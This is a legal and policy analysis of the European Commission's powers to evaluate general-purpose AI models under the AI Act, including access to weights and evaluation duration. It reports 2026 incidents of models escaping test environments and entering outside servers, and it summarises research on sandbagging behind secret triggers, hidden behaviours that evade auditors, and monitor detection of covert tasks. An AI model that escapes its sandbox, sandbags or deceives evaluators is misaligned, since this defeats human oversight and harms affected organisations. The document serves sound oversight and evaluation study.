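These questions became practical on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a sealed testing environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) identifies the two models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. Anthropic then reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Soares, Google disclosed in September that a Gemini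 model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, and lawyers questioned whether it could go further. Bot Mutiny summarises the case against the Commission that Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, made to Euronews. He argued that the Act does not apply to development and testing before a model is on the market, and that the incidents happened during such testing. In his view, an escape does not change this, because it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent has been put into service when it breaks out during development. He added that lawmakers had never envisaged the problem.

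An anonymous Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and "has an impact on the EU market". The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, which operates worldwide. The incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

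The official accepts that the Act does not cover ordinary testing, but assumes that this exclusion ends when the model escapes and that an effect on the EU market is enough to bring the model under the Act. The first assumption is plausible, since a model inside somebody else's servers is no longer only being tested. The second is weak. An impact on the EU market is part of the Act's definition of systemic risk, but placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face by breaking into its servers. The comparison with a virus shows why a rule on escapes would be useful, but a law on the sale of vaccines would not cover an escaped virus without such a rule.

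The Commission also told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use of a model, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. This reading goes further than the guidelines, which count internal use only if it is essential for a product or service or affects people's rights. If ordinary pre-release testing counted as placing a model on the market, Article 2(8) would exclude almost nothing.

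The Commission's best argument may depend on which models were involved. MLex describes the OpenAI models as unreleased, while Faegre Drinker uses that word only for the more powerful one. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in July, Article 2(8) did not exempt the testing of that model, because it excludes only testing "prior to" market placement. The Commission could then investigate GPT-5.6 Sol's systemic risks without having to treat the escape as a commercial act. The power would also cover the unreleased model if it shared a pre-training run with a model already on the market. Otherwise, under Scannell's argument, it would remain outside the power.

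Risto Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. His argument relies on the law's purpose, which courts do consider, but they might still conclude that the Act has a gap that lawmakers must fill. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that if the exclusion did cover models that break out on their own, the Act would need updating. He also thought that judging incidents case by case was "not enough for legal certainty".

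Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. He pointed to EU product liability law, under which a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. He asked whether an AI developer should only have to say that it never wanted an incident to happen, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent it. An evaluation after an escape would be of little use unless the Commission could examine those precautions.

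The Commission already seems to apply at least one duty to incidents in testing. Soares reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to submit a report required under the Act after models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. No court has ruled on whether the duty covers such incidents.

### Whether the Commission can evaluate a model before release

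Article 92 does not expressly cover models before they are placed on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out those still in research or development, and Article 2(8) excludes testing before release from the Act. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), published the day after the Commission's powers took effect, therefore goes too far in reporting, as a general statement, that the Commission "can evaluate models before release".

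The claim has some support in guidelines where the Commission warns that providers outside the Code of Practice may receive more requests for access to evaluate models "throughout the entire model lifecycle". Since the Commission treats the lifecycle as starting with pre-training, it appears to believe it could demand access before release. That warning is not binding, though, and a provider could ask the EU courts to apply Article 2(8) instead.

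"Release" can also mean a public launch, and in that sense the claim is partly right. The Commission can evaluate a model that the public has never seen if the provider already supplies it to a customer in the EU. The Commission also interprets its power as covering an unreleased version of a model already on sale, or a model whose internal use counts as placing it on the market. Its position is weakest for a wholly new model that has not left the company's test computers, either as a product or by accident. It can ask for voluntary access to such a model, but Article 92 does not clearly require the provider to agree. The guidelines also encourage informal cooperation during training.

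### Models, systems and agents

Reports about the summer's incidents usually refer to agents, but Article 92 refers to models. A model takes an input and produces an output. A system is a product built around one or more models, with additions such as an interface, instructions, filters and connections to other software. An agent is software that lets a model act in steps, for example by running a program, reading the result and deciding what to do next. The European Commission says on its AI Act help page that an agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model and count as an AI system, though the law does not define "agent".

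How dangerous a model is depends partly on the system it is built into. A model that can only answer questions in a chat window cannot break into anyone's servers by itself, but an agent built on the same model might. Under Recital 97, the rules for models continue to apply to a model inside a system, so a developer cannot avoid Article 92 by selling only finished products. But testing the model alone might not reveal the cause of faults that come from the product, such as an agent deleting a customer's files because its developer gave it too many permissions.

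### The separate powers over systems

The AI Office has powers over some of these products under Article 75, which the Digital Omnibus rewrote. In Osborne Clarke's copy, the Office is the only supervisor of a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its underlying model. The Office therefore supervises an assistant that OpenAI builds on its own model. If an unrelated hospital supplier builds a product on the same model, a national authority supervises the product and the Commission supervises the model. The Office also supervises systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model.

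There are exceptions even where one company makes both the model and the system. The CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists systems covered by EU product legislation, such as medical devices, as well as certain high-risk systems and systems used in law enforcement, border management, financial institutions or the administration of justice.

Articles 75a to 75d give the AI Office tools that Article 92 does not mention. It can inspect premises, sometimes with a judge's authorisation, and order a company to keep data and documents. It can also order access to a system and explanations of it, make a company's commitments binding, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It may use its powers before opening a formal investigation, which requires reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. It can access source code only if it needs the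 code to assess whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, and only after it has exhausted other checks or found them insufficient.

Article 75 is the better route when the problem lies in the product. For example, a developer's companion app might manipulate vulnerable users through its design and the timing of its messages. Inspectors could examine the app and order the company to preserve its records, whereas testers with access only to the model might see ordinary conversation. Article 92 fits better if the concern is that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, because every product that uses the model would have that ability.

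The Commission might use both routes for a developer's own agent, but the systems route under Article 75 may leave it with little to enforce. Most of the Act's duties for systems concern high-risk uses, prohibited practices and transparency. An agent that a company uses internally to write software may fall into none of these groups, in which case the AI Office would have strong investigative powers but few duties to enforce. Article 75 would not settle the dispute about testing either, because Article 2(8) excludes the testing of systems before release as well as models.

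A national authority investigating a high-risk system can also send the AI Office a reasoned request for information it needs about the system's underlying model, if it has tried every appropriate way to get that information itself. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

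## What each kind of access lets an evaluator find out

What the Commission can learn about a model under Article 92 depends heavily on the access it requests. Article 2(2) of the Implementing Regulation names seven kinds: APIs, internal access, source code, model weights, the hosting infrastructure, the ability to inspect and modify the system state during an interaction, and the access the provider gives its own employees. A request "may include" any of these, or something else, as long as it suits the aims of the evaluation. How far the law lets the Commission go in a particular case is a separate question.

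Researchers usually classify access by how much of a model's inner workings the evaluator can see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use three levels in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, evaluators send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes along with the reasoning it writes before answering. Grey-box access also gives them a limited view of the internals and lets them train the model further on data they choose. White-box access lets them see and change everything inside the model. The Commission's list does not follow these levels, and some items on it could fall under any of them.

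### APIs

An evaluator using an API receives what the provider has set it up to return, which for a public API is usually little more than text. That is enough to test how the model answers exam questions and which requests it refuses, or to connect it to other software and see whether it can finish a long task.

An evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs cannot see why the model gave an answer, and can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Behaviour that depends on an unlikely trigger can therefore stay hidden. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) built a model that did badly at hacking exercises when the list of its tools had the usual four-space indentation, and better when the indentation was two spaces. With only inputs and outputs, an evaluator would have had to try the two-space version by chance to discover this.

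A provider can also build an API that returns much more, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. Suppose a model that answers without reasoning first has a 20% chance of getting a multiple-choice question right. An evaluator who asks the question 100 times can estimate that chance with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. With the probabilities, the evaluator can read the 20% from a single query.

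Charnock and colleagues point out that an API can offer some white-box tools while the weights stay on the provider's servers. If the Commission asked only for "API access", it might get anything from plain text replies to a detailed view of the model's internals, so it would need to list the functions it wants.

### Internal access

The Implementing Regulation does not define "internal access". It could mean access to what exists only inside the provider, such as an unreleased version of the model, which testers would use at the provider's offices or over its private network. It could also mean access to the model's internals, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

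An evaluator with access to the company's unreleased version might discover a dangerous ability that the public version never displays, but could not tell from the outputs alone how the model produced them. An evaluator who could see the internals of the public version could study how it produces its outputs, but might miss that ability. The first kind of access seems the better reading, because the list has a separate entry for inspecting the system state, although this reading overlaps with employee-level access. The ambiguity should do little harm in practice, since the Commission can specify the access it wants in each decision.

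### Source code

Source code is the text of the programs that train and run the model. An evaluator can learn from it how the provider set up training, which filters stand between the user and the model, and whether the software treats some accounts differently. If the provider's system sent known testers to a more cautious model than ordinary customers got, the code might show this.

An evaluator with only the source code would learn little about what the model can do. In ordinary software, programmers write each function into the code, where another programmer can find it. A language model's code only sets out the structure of a very large calculation. The model's abilities depend on the weights, which training produces, so the same code can run a harmless model or a dangerous one.

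For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Someone who read only the software that runs these models would not find the differences between them.

A model's design can also mislead evaluators. Taylor and colleagues took a small model and inserted extra layers that passed their input on unchanged. The model looked bigger but was no more capable, and evaluators who expected more of it became suspicious when it performed like a small model.

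In principle, the Commission could use the code and training data to retrain the model from scratch. For a model in the systemic-risk class, this would be very expensive, and the Commission could learn more from the weights at far lower cost.

### Model weights

An evaluator with the weights and suitable software can run a private copy of the model, as anyone can with an openly released one. The copy does not change during the evaluation, no filter interrupts it, and the evaluator can run it as often as the hardware allows.

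The evaluator can also train the copy further (fine-tuning). A few examples may be enough to remove its refusals or bring out an ability that prompting did not reveal. The evaluator can record activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes while processing an input, and compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to any of these numbers would alter the output. Software can use gradients to search systematically for inputs that break the model's safeguards, whereas a black-box tester would have to guess.

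An evaluator who has the weights still needs to test the model, because nobody can tell what a model has learned by reading billions of numbers. The weights also don't include the training data, the provider's own test results, or the filters and monitoring around the commercial product. Without those filters, the evaluator's copy might help with a request that the commercial product would block. The largest models need a lot of specialised hardware, so the AI Office would gain little from the weights if it had nowhere to run them. Charnock and colleagues mention testing on the provider's premises as an alternative.

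### Hosting infrastructure

The hosting infrastructure is the servers and supporting software on which the provider runs the model. With access to it, an evaluator can see which version customers are using, the order in which filters check a request, and what sets off an alarm. The evaluator could also confirm that the model on the test channel is the one on sale by comparing hashes of the two sets of weights. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash.

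The other main use of this access is to check security. Evaluators could find out who can copy the weights and how well the provider seals off its test environments. For example, they could check whether a test computer had an open connection to the internet, which they couldn't learn from a model's answers. After the escapes of summer 2026, these checks might interest the Commission more than another set of test questions.

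But an evaluator who inspected only the servers would not know how dangerous the model was. Their configuration might show, for example, that a filter checks every request about pathogens, but not how many dangerous requests get past it.

### Inspecting and modifying the system state

The regulation doesn't define "system state" either. The term could mean only the model's activations, or it could also include everything an agent holds while it works, such as its instructions, notes, opened files and tool results. An evaluator with the broader access could pause an agent halfway through a task, change a tool result, and see whether the agent detects the change or behaves differently.

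Two common techniques work on a model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recognise a pattern in the activations, such as the difference between statements the model treats as true and those it treats as false. To steer a model, researchers compute the difference between its activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as ones containing honest and dishonest replies. They then add this difference to the activations while the model runs and check whether its answers change.

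Results from both techniques are hard to interpret. A lie-detecting probe may give a high score because the model lied, or because an odd turn of phrase resembled the lies in the probe's training data. If steering changes an answer, it may have uncovered something the model was hiding or merely disrupted the model.

### Employee-level access

The last item on the list is "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". A salesperson may be able to use only the public product, while an engineer on the training team may be able to open the weights, run unreleased versions and read the training logs. Since the regulation refers to all levels, the Commission can ask for the same access as the engineer.

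Such access could combine most of the other six kinds and add the company's own knowledge of the model. Charnock and colleagues list information that helps evaluators: which topics the company kept out of the training data, how it filtered the data, full transcripts of its internal tests, and the thresholds that trigger its filters. For example, if the company had tried to remove dangerous virology from the training data, evaluators who knew this could test whether the removal had worked. Evaluators could also see whether the technical documentation reported typical results from the company's tests or only the best ones.

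An evaluator with an engineer's account still cannot look up what no employee has measured. The account also takes longer to use than an API, so evaluators who had a week would have to choose between reading the company's files and testing the model.

### Versions with and without safeguards

Evaluators with very deep access can still reach the wrong conclusion if they test the wrong version of a model. A test with the safeguards on measures the remaining risk, which is what an ordinary user or a determined attacker can get out of the model despite its refusals and filters. The same test with the safeguards off measures the model's underlying ability, which matters because somebody may break the safeguards or steal the weights, and because the company's own staff may use the model without safeguards. For such tests, some developers keep a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to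 refuse harmful requests.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published a test of underlying ability on 1 December 2026. It built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to find out whether a model could discover its own way into a well-designed network, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Unlike earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no planted weakness. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

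The AI Security Institute ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance in public use. The models also had an advantage because no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

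A tester using the public API could easily have missed the result. The Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released it, when the model was not available through the public API. After the release, safeguards might have blocked the attack at an early step. If the tester had recorded twelve blocked runs as failures, GPT-6.2 Astra would have looked no more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

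Even a careful tester can't always tell whether a model is refusing a task or failing at it. Taylor and colleagues warn that training a model not to refuse may remove only the open refusals and leave a model that quietly underperforms.

But the Institute's figures don't measure how hard it would be for a criminal to make the public version do the same. To find that out, the Commission would have to repeat the test with the safeguards on and let its testers attack them. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) asked the Commission to state in the regulation that it may demand both versions. The final text does not mention versions, though an access decision could name them among the components the provider must supply.

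### Experiments on depth of access

Outside testers have rarely had deep access to commercial models. Charnock and colleagues surveyed public reports and found that evaluators working with providers often get only black-box access, limited information, and days rather than weeks for testing. As of January 2026, they knew of no white-box test by an external evaluator on a closed model. Fine-tuning was less rare, and they considered the leading companies clearly able to provide their middle level of access, which includes it.

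METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said in April 2025 that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's real ability in a test. Uuk, who quotes the remark, concludes that METR could not have detected sandbagging without access to the model's internal reasoning.

Most of the evidence on what deeper access would add comes from experiments on open models. Taylor and colleagues staged a contest to see whether evaluators could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models and trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a weaker model unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them had distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

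A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging. It received the weights and had 160 hours of staff time to study transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes, but it could not train the models. In a second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train them. The table gives the probability of sandbagging that the team assigned to each model. A verdict counted as correct if the team assigned at least 90% to a sandbagger or at most 50% to an honest model.

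| Model | True behaviour | Verdict without training | Verdict with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of test | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than chance. Cedar imitated the weaker model so well that its transcripts contained nothing suspicious, and the team named it as the only model fit for use. Probes did indicate deception in Cedar, but the team did not trust them, partly because double negatives also triggered them in other models.

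Training revealed that Cedar had been scoring below its real ability. The team trained it repeatedly on a single correct solution to a test, and its scores then rose far more than one example could plausibly explain. The method was not perfect, since it also raised Baobab's score on a hard science test by 10 percentage points, although Baobab had not been underperforming. The team ran out of time before it could try the method on Oak's hacking exercises. A later check found that training would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points.

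The evaluators had the weights in both phases, so the contest did not compare a public API with full access. The improvement came from permission to train the model, which a provider could offer through an API without handing over the weights. If the Commission suspected sandbagging, it would have good reason to ask for fine-tuning even if it did not ask for the weights. The result may not carry over fully to real cases, because a secret trigger might be easier to undo than underperformance that a model developed by itself. The contest also casts some doubt on Uuk's point about internal reasoning, because Cedar and Oak had learned to underperform without writing down a plan that an evaluator could read.

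In some cases an evaluator cannot tell from outputs alone whether a model is lying. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. One was lying and the other was not, but with their reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure and the same denial. A probe on the models' activations caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

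The probes' advantage over AI monitors that read text nearly disappeared when the text contained clues. In the same work, agents carried out ordinary computer tasks, and some were also told to pursue a hidden task. Probes and text monitors scored each step for suspicion, and were judged by the chance that they would rate a random harmful step as more suspicious than a random harmless one. The best probe reached 98.7% on one set of tasks and 98.0% on another, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best text monitor. The gap might have been even smaller if the text monitors had been able to read the agents' reasoning, but the probes took far less compute to run.

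*AuditBench* found that examining a model's internals often helped less than prompting it better. An AI agent investigated each of the 56 models and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Its success rate was highest, at 58.0%, when a second AI model wrote many varied text openings for the target model to continue. The best white-box tools helped with some models but were less successful than this approach overall. One kind of steering, meant to make the models more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%.

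Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes underused a tool or failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence, so human experts might do better. The successful black-box tools removed the usual conversation format or wrote the start of the model's reply. A public API may not allow this, so even an evaluator who never looks inside the model could need special access.

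Other work has produced similarly mixed results. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models and had an AI auditor look for them. All three white-box tools helped the auditor find racial bias, but steering made age bias harder to find. The auditor also did well without these tools when a model tended to mention its bias openly. Probes vary from model to model and struggle to recognise new types of deception, according to a review of earlier studies in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

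All of these experiments are limited because researchers planted the behaviour they were looking for. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that a tool that succeeds with planted behaviours may not succeed with ones that arise naturally. It would be sensible for the Commission to start with varied prompts and fine-tuning, and to look at activations when the outputs leave a specific question open.

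### Speed and capacity

Even the right kind of access may not be enough for an evaluation if there is too little of it. Article 2(1) lets the Commission set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before each response) and throughput (the amount of text the model can process in a given time). "Performance" could mean the speed of the hardware or the quality of the answers. The Commission might want to specify both, since a provider could save computing power by giving the model less time to reason.

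Latency matters most for agents, which must wait for each result before taking the next step. Over 2,000 steps, a 30-second delay per step adds almost 17 hours. Slow equipment can also change the score. Taylor and colleagues dropped a tic-tac-toe test for two of their models because many runs exceeded the time limit, and some results differed significantly between more and less powerful machines.

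Throughput limits how often evaluators can repeat a test. In spring 2026, the AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at attacking an earlier simulated network. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), and the model completed the whole attack in three of the ten. Suppose the Commission runs a similar test on a new model that also has a 30% chance of success, every attempt uses all 100 million tokens, and the provider's API allows 10,000 tokens a minute. One attempt would take about a week and have a 70% chance of failing, and ten attempts would take about ten weeks.

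One attempt then takes 10,000 minutes, or almost seven days, so the testers can complete one in a week, with a 70% chance that it fails. In four weeks they can complete four, and the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or 24%. They could conclude very little from four failures, because even a model that succeeded half the time would fail four times in a row about one time in sixteen.

If the provider raised the limit to 100,000 tokens a minute, the testers could complete ten attempts in the first week, which would reduce the chance of seeing no success to below 3%.

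The testers could fit in more attempts by stopping each one at 10 million tokens, but they would then measure what the model can do with a tenth of the budget. They would learn more by counting partial progress, which a simple count of successes leaves out. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps per attempt, so its seven unsuccessful attempts must have averaged about 18.

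Evaluators may also need to run many copies of a model at once. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median time would take nearly eight days if done one after another, but the Institute tested the model over four days. Several runs must therefore have overlapped, which a strict limit on simultaneous requests would have prevented.

Providers must also ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede an appropriate evaluation, even if the Commission has set no minimum figures. Whether a constraint breaches this duty depends on the test. A limit of 10,000 tokens a minute would ruin the network test, but an exam of 500 questions that used 2,000 tokens each would take only 100 minutes, which nobody could reasonably call a material impediment.

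Filters and automatic account suspensions could also count as constraints, and perhaps terms of use that forbid security testing could too. Researchers already run into such obstacles. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues left commercial models such as Claude Opus 5.5 out of one comparison of monitors because those models blocked too many requests.

### How long access lasts

The "time limit" in the Implementing Regulation is the deadline by which the provider must give access. Neither the regulation nor Article 92 sets a minimum duration for that access. Uuk criticised this gap in the draft. He wanted the length of an evaluation to reflect the model's complexity and risk, with the option of an extension, but the final text leaves the length to each access decision.

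Under the Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations that signatories carry out or commission. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, and that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. This minimum does not bind the Commission, but the Code's figure would be a reasonable starting point, and a provider that had signed the Code would find it hard to argue that the figure is excessive.

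The time the Commission needs also depends on what it has prepared. The AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy before testing GPT-6.2 Astra for four days. If the Commission already has suitable tests, it may need only brief access, but designing them after access begins could use up most of the 20 days.

The longer an evaluation takes, the more likely the provider is to update the model before the testers finish. Their early and late results might then describe different versions, and neither may be the one on sale. The Commission could prevent this by requiring the provider to keep the tested version available and unchanged until the evaluation ends.

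## How deep access may lawfully go

Article 92(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Implementing Regulation names five more kinds of access, including access to the model weights, the hosting infrastructure and whatever the provider's own employees can use. A committee of member-state representatives backed that regulation, but the European Parliament had no vote on it. The Commission can rely on the whole list if it only gives examples of what the Act already covers. If parts of the list go further, a provider could ask the EU courts to disregard those parts. No court has yet ruled on whether the list goes beyond the Act.

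### What an implementing act may do

The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets lawmakers leave detailed rules to the Commission through two kinds of act. Delegated acts, under Article 290, may supplement or amend the non-essential parts of a law. Implementing acts, under Article 291, set uniform conditions for applying a law but may not add to it. The Parliament and the Council can object to a delegated act, while the member states supervise an implementing act before the Commission adopts it. *Delegation of Rulemaking Powers to the European Commission Post-Lisbon* treats the choice between the two as a constitutional matter for this reason.

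The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set out the limits on implementing acts in *European Parliament v Commission* (2014), a dispute about a network that helps people find jobs in other member states. An implementing act may give further detail if it pursues the law's essential aims and is necessary or appropriate to put the law into practice. It may not supplement or amend the law, even in minor respects. The Court rejected the Parliament's argument that the Commission's rules for the network did so.

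On 28 February 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the same test in *Fenix International*. Fenix runs OnlyFans, a website where creators sell content to subscribers. An implementing regulation presumed that such a platform sells in its own name and therefore owes value added tax (VAT) on everything a subscriber pays, not just on its own fee. Fenix argued that this rule added to the EU's VAT Directive, but the Court held that it only clarified the directive. Both judgments upheld rules much more specific than the law behind them, which is encouraging for the Commission.

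Other judgments support the critics. In *European Parliament v Council* (2012), the Court annulled implementing rules that let border guards stop, search and board ships at sea. It held that lawmakers must decide on powers that interfere so seriously with fundamental rights. The Commission also can't settle the matter by calling its list a clarification. According to Chambers' *Food hygiene for fish*, it tried that defence for new hygiene rules on fish processing, but the General Court, the EU's lower court, rejected it in September 2025 because the rules imposed new obligations.

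The closest recent case is the General Court's *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025). Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission charges the largest platforms a yearly fee that depends on their number of users. For the 2023 fees, it devised a common method of counting users and annexed it to each fee decision, an implementing act. The court annulled TikTok's fee decision because the DSA required the Commission to lay down the method in a delegated act, with the scrutiny that involves, though it agreed that a common method made sense. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on this case and a similar one brought by Meta, *Digital Services Act* (2025), calls the method "an essential and indispensable element" of the fee.

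A provider could try to use this judgment against the access list, but the DSA required a delegated act, while Article 92(6) requires the Commission to set out the "detailed arrangements and the conditions" for evaluations in an implementing act. The Commission therefore chose the right kind of act, and a provider would have to show that the act's content goes too far. There is no sharp test for this. In *Delegated and Implementing Acts*, Craig calls even the general boundary between the two kinds of act "fragile".

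### The argument that the list only spells out the Act

The case for the Commission runs roughly as follows.

1. Article 92(3) gives access to the model through "appropriate technical means and tools". The word "including" makes source code an example, so other means can qualify.
2. A means is appropriate if it lets the Commission do what Article 92(1) allows, which is to check compliance or investigate systemic risks.
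3. Some of these questions need more than an API and source code. An evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding an ability may have to train it further or examine its internal workings.
4. Article 92(6) requires the Commission to set the detailed arrangements for evaluations, and a list of the available means is such an arrangement.
5. The list therefore adds detail to a power that the Act already contains.

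BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposes the list, but in its comments on the draft regulation it called the wording of Article 92(3) "deliberately open-ended". It argued that the Act ties this wording to the purpose of the evaluation, and objected that the draft went "considerably further".

The fourth step is less secure. An arrangement could be procedural, such as the timetable or the channel through which the provider supplies access. Whether the Commission may see the weights at all looks more like a question about the extent of the power itself. However, Article 92(6) also refers to "conditions" for evaluations, and if nothing indicated the possible means of access, a provider would learn what the power covers only when it received a decision.

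### The argument that the list adds to the Act

The opposing argument starts from the same wording.

1. An implementing act may not add to the law.
2. APIs and source code show what kind of means the lawmakers had in mind. An API lets the Commission use a model, and source code lets it read how the software works. Neither hands over the trained model.
3. Where the lawmakers wanted to give access to a trained model's parameters, or to a company's premises, they wrote this into the Act and attached conditions.
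4. Weights and employee-level access are far more intrusive than an API. Anyone who copies the weights has the product itself, and an employee may be able to see the whole company's work.
5. The lawmakers should decide on such a serious extension themselves, so the Commission could not make it in an implementing act.

CCIA Europe (2026), an association of computer, communications and internet companies, took this line and called the access in the draft "unlimited". Its argument is weaker for source code than for the rest of the list, because Article 92(3) expressly names source code. BSA also wanted source code removed from the list, as it saw little benefit and feared that secrets might reach competitors. The Commission could choose not to request source code in a particular case, but deleting it from the list would not have removed the power to request it.

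The comparison with APIs and source code is also a weaker argument against access to weights than it first appears. The Act gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and the weights are most of what distinguishes one model from another. It would be odd if lawmakers had let the Commission read the source code, which a company may share between several models, but barred it from the weights that make one of them dangerous. The critics' best evidence is therefore in other parts of the Act.

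### Source code and parameters elsewhere in the Act

National market surveillance authorities have their own access rules, which the European Commission's *Article 74* reproduces. They get full access to the documentation for a high-risk AI system and the data sets used to develop it, where appropriate through an API or "other relevant technical means and tools enabling remote access". They can see the source code only on a reasoned request and under the same two conditions as the AI Office: they must need it to assess the system, and other checks must have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

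Annex VII of the AI Act covers notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk systems before sale. A notified body can obtain access to a system's trained models, including their "relevant parameters". This is the Act's clearest reference to weights, which are parameters. The notified body must need the access for its assessment, have exhausted all other reasonable means, and give reasons. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies. A separate point of the annex lets notified bodies enter the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems.

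Critics can conclude from this that the lawmakers distinguished parameters from APIs and other technical tools, which appear in another point of the same annex, and that they regarded access to parameters as a last resort. On this view, it would be surprising if a general phrase allowed the Commission to obtain the weights of a far more valuable model without any of those conditions.

The Commission can draw the opposite conclusion. The lawmakers made access a last resort for source code in Article 74 and for parameters in Annex VII, but they put no such condition on source code in Article 92. They also limited Article 74 to tools "enabling remote access" but left those words out of Article 92. If they deliberately gave the Commission freer access to a model's source code than national authorities have to a system's, they may have meant the same for weights.

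The difference in treatment also has a plausible reason. A notified body may be a private company that deals with several competing providers, and it examines systems routinely. The Commission can examine a model only on one of the two grounds in Article 92(1), and to check compliance it must first find the documents insufficient. Investigating a systemic risk doesn't require that step, so a provider facing such an investigation could rely more strongly on the comparison with Annex VII.

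Lawmakers left Article 92 unchanged when they adopted the Digital Omnibus on 8 July 2026, almost four months after the Commission had published a draft that mentioned weights and employee-level access. The Commission could take this as acceptance of its reading, but the lawmakers were amending other parts of the Act, and courts seldom infer much from silence. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office express powers to inspect companies that make AI systems, which suggests that the lawmakers did not expect such powers to follow from general wording.

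### Inspections under the Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act

The Commission also enforces two laws on large technology companies, the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates powerful "gatekeeper" platforms. Both laws expressly let the Commission enter a company's premises, copy records and question staff during an inspection. They also let it demand access to algorithms and explanations of how they work, and order a company to keep documents. Neither law mentions model weights, so the AI Act's reference to source code is in one respect more precise than either.

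The Omnibus brought AI systems close to this level. While the Council was negotiating it, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described the planned inspections as comparable to those in competition law, with access to "premises, documents, employees and data". The adopted text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets officials enter an operator's premises in the EU, copy its records, ask its staff for explanations and seal rooms for the duration of the inspection. They may also inspect remotely.

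| Power | DSA and DMA | Article 75a (AI systems) | Article 92 (models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter business premises | Yes | Yes, in the EU | Not mentioned |
| Question staff during an inspection | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Technical access | Algorithms and data, with explanations | The system, with explanations | The model, through APIs and other technical means, including source code |
| Order a company to keep documents | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
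| Use outside experts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

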